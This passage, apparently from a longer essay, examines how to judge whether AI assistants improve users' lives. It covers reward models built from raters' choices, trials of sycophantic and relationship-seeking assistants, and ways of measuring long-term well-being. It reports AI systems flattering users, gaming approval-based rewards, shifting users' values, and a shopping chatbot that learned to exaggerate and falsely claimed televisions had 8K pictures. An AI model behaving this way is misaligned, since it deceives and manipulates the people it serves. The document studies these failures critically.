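The poorest family in a rich village may be better off than most families in a poor one, but ranking each village separately can't show this. In the Indonesian experiment, the researchers therefore had to use other data to set the number of recipients in each subvillage before the meetings. They applied the same quotas to the formula, although it predicts consumption in rupiah and so can compare households across subvillages. Without the quotas, the formula's error rate would have been 6 percentage points lower than the community methods', about twice the gap they found.

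The Bradley–Terry model can't put households from different villages on one scale if nobody compares a household in one village with a household in another. We could multiply every strength in one village by ten, and the model's predictions for the comparisons people made would stay the same. The residents of Dar es Salaam could put the whole city on one scale because they knew areas in different parts of it, but few people know individual families in several villages.

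Facilitators could make the villages' rankings comparable by adding cards for the same few imaginary families to every deck, like the families that people in Tajikistan placed on a ladder. If one village puts an imaginary family near the bottom of the string and another puts it near the middle, the second village is probably poorer. This works only if both villages judge the family by the same standard. To check, interviewers could measure the consumption of a few real households on either side of the family's card in each village.

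## Whether the judgments hold when the AI system influences the person judging

A chat assistant may change what its user thinks a good life is, whereas a formula that predicts consumption doesn't change how villagers think about poverty. The assistant may talk with her every day about her friends, her job and her health, and her view may have changed by the time anyone asks whether it has made her life better. Developers also train assistants to earn people's approval, so an assistant can learn to influence the judgments that should test it.

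### How choices between replies become a reward

In the usual training method, a rater reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, typically with the Bradley–Terry model that put the neighbourhoods of Dar es Salaam on one scale. If r is the reward for a reply, the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B is

P = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

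Suppose raters prefer a sympathetic reply to a blunt one three times out of four. The sympathetic reply's reward is then higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The developer adjusts the assistant to make high-reward replies more likely.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that rating replies works when a rater can judge success at once, as with a clear explanation or working code. It works less well when someone asks for help with a relationship or a hard decision. Suppose a woman asks whether to confront her sister. A rater can see which reply is kinder, but nobody knows whether the sisters will still be speaking in a month. The rater may also be a stranger to both of them. Asking the woman a month later whether her life has improved is a different test, because she answers for herself and has seen what happened.

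Developers rely on quick choices partly because later outcomes are hard to learn from. If the woman has 60 conversations with the assistant in a month, each with ten replies, her one answer at the end of the month has to serve as feedback on 600 replies. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and think it pushes training towards whatever developers can measure immediately.

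### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please and agree with users sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' reaction and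 launched the update, then began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI withdrew the update and admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how users' preferences develop over time. The case shows that an update can do well on users' immediate reactions and still be one its developer soon regrets. However, the withdrawal reflects OpenAI's judgment of how the model behaved and doesn't measure harm to users.

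### What people liked and how they were doing later

Several randomised trials have measured both. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an assistant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the assistant by adjusting the model's internal activity along a direction linked to relationship-seeking. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with the warmest joking, displaying emotion and claiming lived experience. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two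 to three weeks later.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,400 American adults for three weeks as they used a flattering assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, often ones in which the assistant's agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analysed data from 992 people who asked an assistant for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the assistant remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long survey about the user, and the third had neither. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 486 American students, giving some a well-being app with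 a chatbot for six weeks and putting the others on a waiting list.

| Trial | What users liked or reported | Outcome at the end or at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | They found relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones at first, and 4 points more by the end | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 76% said they had followed the personal advice | Well-being no better than after talking about hobbies |
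| Ibrahim and colleagues | They found the flattering assistant more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one | Lower satisfaction with real social contact, and no difference in emotional well-being |
| Akbulut and colleagues | They found every version more useful as the days went on | No difference between versions in regret or confidence in coping; comfort with human advisers fell in two of the three groups |
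| Cachia and colleagues | 58% mentioned better overall well-being when asked what using the app was like | More positive feelings and less loneliness than on the waiting list, but no effect on depression or anxiety |

Kirk and colleagues' result is strong evidence that the more engaging, relationship-seeking assistants brought little benefit over a month. The estimated difference in emotional health between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect. People felt better right after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but this improvement shrank over the weeks.

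People came to enjoy the assistant less, but their wish for it did not fade. Those who used relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more likely to want AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want their assistant more while liking it less. If a company treated users' wish to keep an assistant as proof of its benefit, it would conclude that these people had benefited.

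In this trial, a question about helpfulness would have served the company better, because participants rated the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others, either at the start or later. But asking about helpfulness isn't always safer, since Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the flattering assistant as more helpful too.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked people whether following the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. Among people who had talked about hobbies instead, those who followed the assistant's suggestions also answered about one point higher than those who didn't. People who act on suggestions may be readier to change their lives anyway, or they may report what they think researchers hope to hear. A company that surveyed only its advice-seekers would probably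 take their higher answers as evidence that the advice worked.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up, when both groups felt roughly as they had at the start. Everyone in the trial had talked to the AI, so the comparison can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did.

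These trials mostly used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, which are well behind current models. Today's assistants could have larger effects in either direction.

### A trial in which the two agreed

The students in Cachia and colleagues' trial said the app had helped them, and their scores on well-being scales were consistent with this. After six weeks, their positive feelings were 0.33 standard deviations above those of students on the waiting list. Their resilience and sense of belonging also improved. Their flourishing scores stayed level, while those of the waiting-list group fell.

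The app may have worked because it encouraged people to do things away from it. After a short conversation, it suggested activities such as paying someone a compliment, taking a walk in nature or writing in a journal. An assistant that gets its user to ring a friend can do her good even if she enjoys talking to the assistant less.

This result calls for caution because students on the waiting list received nothing in place of the app, so attention or the expectation of benefit could explain part of the difference. This concern is serious because members of Luettgau and colleagues' hobby group were just as convinced as the advice-seekers that following the suggestions had helped. The students' own accounts and the well-being scales could also share an error, since both are self-reports by people who knew they had the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and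 a third owns shares in it.

Feeds raise the same question. On Kuaishou, engagement and stated satisfaction broadly agreed, but viewers were judging a single video on the spot. A viewer may be satisfied with a video at midnight but wish the next morning that she had gone to bed. The agreement also cannot show whether months of using the feed have changed what she finds satisfying.

### Evidence that assistants change the standard

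Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering assistant seems to have changed how people saw their friends and families. Participants who used it rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral assistant. They spent about as much time with other people as before, which suggests their view of these relationships changed more than their behaviour. Participants who used the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, while the gap was 0.13 points for those who used the flattering one.

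In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the flattering assistant led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. The effect was small (0.18 standard deviations), but it fits the explanation that easy understanding from an AI leads people to expect more of everyone else. People could then rate an assistant above their friends partly because it has made their friends seem worse.

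The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the difference was about a fifth of a point. The comparison is with the neutral assistant, so it doesn't show how either group would have felt with no assistant. The flattering assistant also gave more self-centred advice, and people who followed it may have had worse conversations with their friends. Researchers could test whether standards changed by asking participants to rate the same recorded conversation between two friends at the beginning and end of the study. If ratings fell only among people with the flattering assistant, their standards would have risen.

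Assistants can also change which source of support people prefer. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The shift occurred both in people who had originally wanted the AI and in those who had wanted a stranger.

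The team also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a person. They could choose both.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
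|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, and preferences barely changed in the non-personal group, so the passing of a month doesn't explain the shift. However, the 981 people were fewer than half of the 2,539 who enrolled, and those who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out.

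A change in preference isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who had never discussed a personal problem with an AI may have learned that it was better at this than she thought. After five minutes with the AI, people rated its emotional support more highly than they had expected to. By Mill's rule, they had become more competent judges. But this explains less well why fewer people would choose a human, because participants had learned nothing new about their friends. Some may have felt, though, that they no longer needed both the AI and their friends for support.

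In the short experiments, Shi and colleagues found that participants rated the AI above a human stranger only if they had wanted the AI. But another model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had chosen an AI. A developer who compares ratings from volunteers with ratings from people who had no choice could therefore attribute a difference to the quality of the replies when it came from whether people wanted an AI.

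Familiarity can also raise ratings. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people rated the assistant's usefulness about half a point higher on the fifth day than on the first, and the rise was similar whether or not the assistant knew anything about them. A company that saw ratings rise in the week after it added a memory feature might credit the feature, although ratings would have risen without it. Part of the rise across groups could come from people getting used to AI advice, without the advice being any better. People in the memory group and the group without personalisation also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group did not. This difference was clearest for advice from experts.

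### When the verdicts before and after disagree

Write x₀ for a person's situation before she had the assistant and x₁ for her situation now. Let U_s(x) be how good she finds situation x when she judges by standard s. Her comparative judgment is

V(s) = U_s(x₁) − U_s(x₀)

Researchers want V to depend only on the two situations. If the assistant can also change s, it can raise V without improving x₁.

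Higher expectations cancel out, as they did for the woman with the new water pipe, but a change in how much someone cares about different parts of life does not cancel out.

Suppose Leila uses an assistant for a year. Her closeness to her friends falls from 6 to 4, while the ease of finding someone to talk to rises from 4 to 7, because the assistant is always available. At the start, she gives closeness a weight of 0.7 and ease a weight of 0.3. By that standard, the year has made her worse off:

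0.7 × (4 − 6) + 0.3 × (7 − 4) = −1.4 + 0.9 = −0.5

Over the year, the assistant has often told her that friends who don't understand her at once aren't worth the trouble. She now gives closeness a weight of 0.3 and ease a weight of 0.7, so she judges that she is better off:

0.3 × (4 − 6) + 0.7 × (7 − 4) = −0.6 + 2.1 = +1.5

The two verdicts differ whenever the weight on closeness starts above 0.6 and ends below it, so even a small change in her values, such as a fall from 0.62 to 0.58, would be enough.

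Using another kind of self-report wouldn't solve the problem. If Leila rated her life by adding up the weighted scores, she would have given it 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 at the start and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.1 at the end, so her satisfaction would also rise. If the company offered her a choice between her old life and her new one, she would now take the new one. In all three tests, she judges by the standard that the assistant has changed.

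Her later verdict could still be right. People often come to care about different things for good reasons, like the injured runner who discovers painting. If Leila had found that her old friends belittled her, and the assistant had only helped her notice, most people would trust her new standard more than her old one. Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences have the same difficulty telling growth from resignation. But the company can't cite her new standard as evidence that the assistant helped, because the assistant produced it. It should report both verdicts and find out why they differ.

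### Asking later

The simplest remedy is to wait before asking people for their judgments, because judgments made right after a conversation reflect its novelty and the mood it left people in, which can contribute to present-state bias. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the relationship-seeking assistants as far more engaging in the first session, but about 60% of that advantage had disappeared by the twentieth. A developer who had chosen between the versions on the first day would have overestimated how much people would like the relationship-seeking ones in the long run.

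Waiting doesn't restore Leila's old standard. If she keeps using the assistant, her weights may move further from where they began. The company could ask her after several weeks without it, to see whether her new standard depends on continued use. But people who miss an assistant may overrate it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations increased most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Waiting longer also gives people more time to forget what life was like before they had the assistant.

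### Judging after seeing the consequences

A person who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot had access to the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. The study's measure gives 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's need. For a suitable product, it gives the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

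Suppose a customer wants a television with a very sharp "8K" picture. She considers one that costs $1,000, when the cheapest suitable model would cost $800. If it has an 8K picture, the purchase is worth 0.8. The real chance of this is only 20%, but the chatbot persuades her that it is 90%. She expects

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62

while the purchase is really worth

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.64

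A customer gives the chatbot a high rating, though she would be better off leaving the shop. If the developer uses her rating as a reward, the chatbot learns to exaggerate.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on two kinds of feedback, with another AI model playing the customers. With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The trained chatbot told one customer that two televisions had an 8K picture when none did. With hindsight feedback, customers rated the chatbot after learning how the purchase had turned out. Satisfaction and real value then rose together, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions was suitable. A study with human participants also favoured the chatbots trained with hindsight.

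Developers don't have to wait for real purchases, because a model can simulate the outcome. The method's main strength is that even if the simulation is wrong, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading people, as long as the simulating model doesn't see what the chatbot told the customer.

Having people judge after they know the outcome corrects for false predictions but not for changed standards. Liang and colleagues' theory assumes that what the customer wants doesn't change. If the chatbot persuaded her that she had never needed an 8K picture, she could know exactly what she had bought and still be pleased. Leila also knows how her year turned out when she gives her verdict of +1.5, but her standards may have changed. A year of friendships would also be much harder to simulate than the purchase of a television.

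### Comparing users with people who had no assistant

A randomised group without the assistant shows what would have happened anyway, but what the comparison can show depends on what this group does instead. Cachia and colleagues put theirs on a waiting list, so their trial can show whether having the app was better than not having it. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, the comparison group chatted about hobbies, which can show whether personal advice adds anything to an ordinary chat.

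Comparing users with an untreated group doesn't by itself show whether the users' standards changed. Suppose a thousand users had the same year as Leila, and a similar group without the assistant had no change in their lives or values. The users' average verdict would be +1.5 and the other group's 0. The trial would correctly show that the assistant raised verdicts by 1.5 points, but the users would be half a point worse off by the standards they began with.

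To separate the two effects, the company would have to measure everyone's weights before the trial, for example by having people choose between small gains in closeness and in ease. It could then judge the changes in their lives by both the old weights and the new:

1.5 = −0.5 + 2.0

The first part is the change in their lives, judged by their original standards, and the second comes from the change in those standards. If the untreated group's weights had changed as well, the company would know that the assistant wasn't responsible for all of the second part. Measuring weights for two aspects of life would take far fewer questions than the hundreds of choices people made about 126 aspects. But people might leave out something that later turns out to matter, and their first weights could be based on poor guesses about what they would enjoy.

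In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the group without AI completed surveys only at the beginning and end, whereas the other participants also answered questions every week. A company that wants to compare how standards change during a study has to ask both groups the same questions at the same times.

### Judges outside the conversation

An assistant can't flatter its judges if it isn't talking to them. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the judges were people with experience of giving advice, including teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. For each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, they compared two popular human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without being told which was which. They ranked the AI replies higher, and the gap widened when they were asked about long-term benefit instead of overall effectiveness.

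This is some evidence that the AI replies did more than please the people who received them. But the judges were predicting the benefit, and nobody in the study experienced the results of following the advice. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people followed advice from GPT-4o, but it brought no lasting gain over talking about hobbies. The two studies tested different advice, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show why a favourable prediction from outsiders can't replace a follow-up. Kumar and colleagues also found that small changes in the question altered which AI model came out ahead.

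Outside judges could instead compare real outcomes. A researcher could describe a month of Leila's life before she had the assistant and a month after, including how she slept, whom she saw and how her work went, without revealing which month was which. Judges who cared about friendship as much as Leila used to would say that her life had got worse. The assistant would not have influenced their answer, but it would reflect their own values, and they might not know that one of her friends had treated her badly. Giving them a statement of what she wanted before she began using the assistant would help.

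Such judges may also become hard to find. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. People who have never used an assistant could serve as judges instead, but they may be older or more suspicious of AI than those who have.

### Training for longer-term benefit

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Training would reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users could choose the assistant's role, from a "concierge" that carries out requests to a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

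Letting people choose the assistant's role in advance respects their freedom and lets them record a standard before the assistant can influence it. If someone asks for a coach and says she wants to see her friends more often, the company can later check whether she sees them more, as well as whether she is pleased with the assistant.

Some of the proposed rewards would be easier than others to satisfy without helping people. An assistant trained to reduce regret could lower the regret people report by helping them make better decisions, or by persuading them that their bad decisions were good. Progress towards goals is harder to fake if people set the goals themselves beforehand, but an assistant that helps to set them could suggest ones that are easy to reach.

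Many people may not choose such a mode. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best than that it gave the most useful advice. These participants chose after three short exchanges with each assistant, so their choices don't show which one they would want for a year of advice. Someone who has to pick a role before the conversation starts may choose differently, as people do when they sign up with a strict trainer whose sessions they won't always enjoy.
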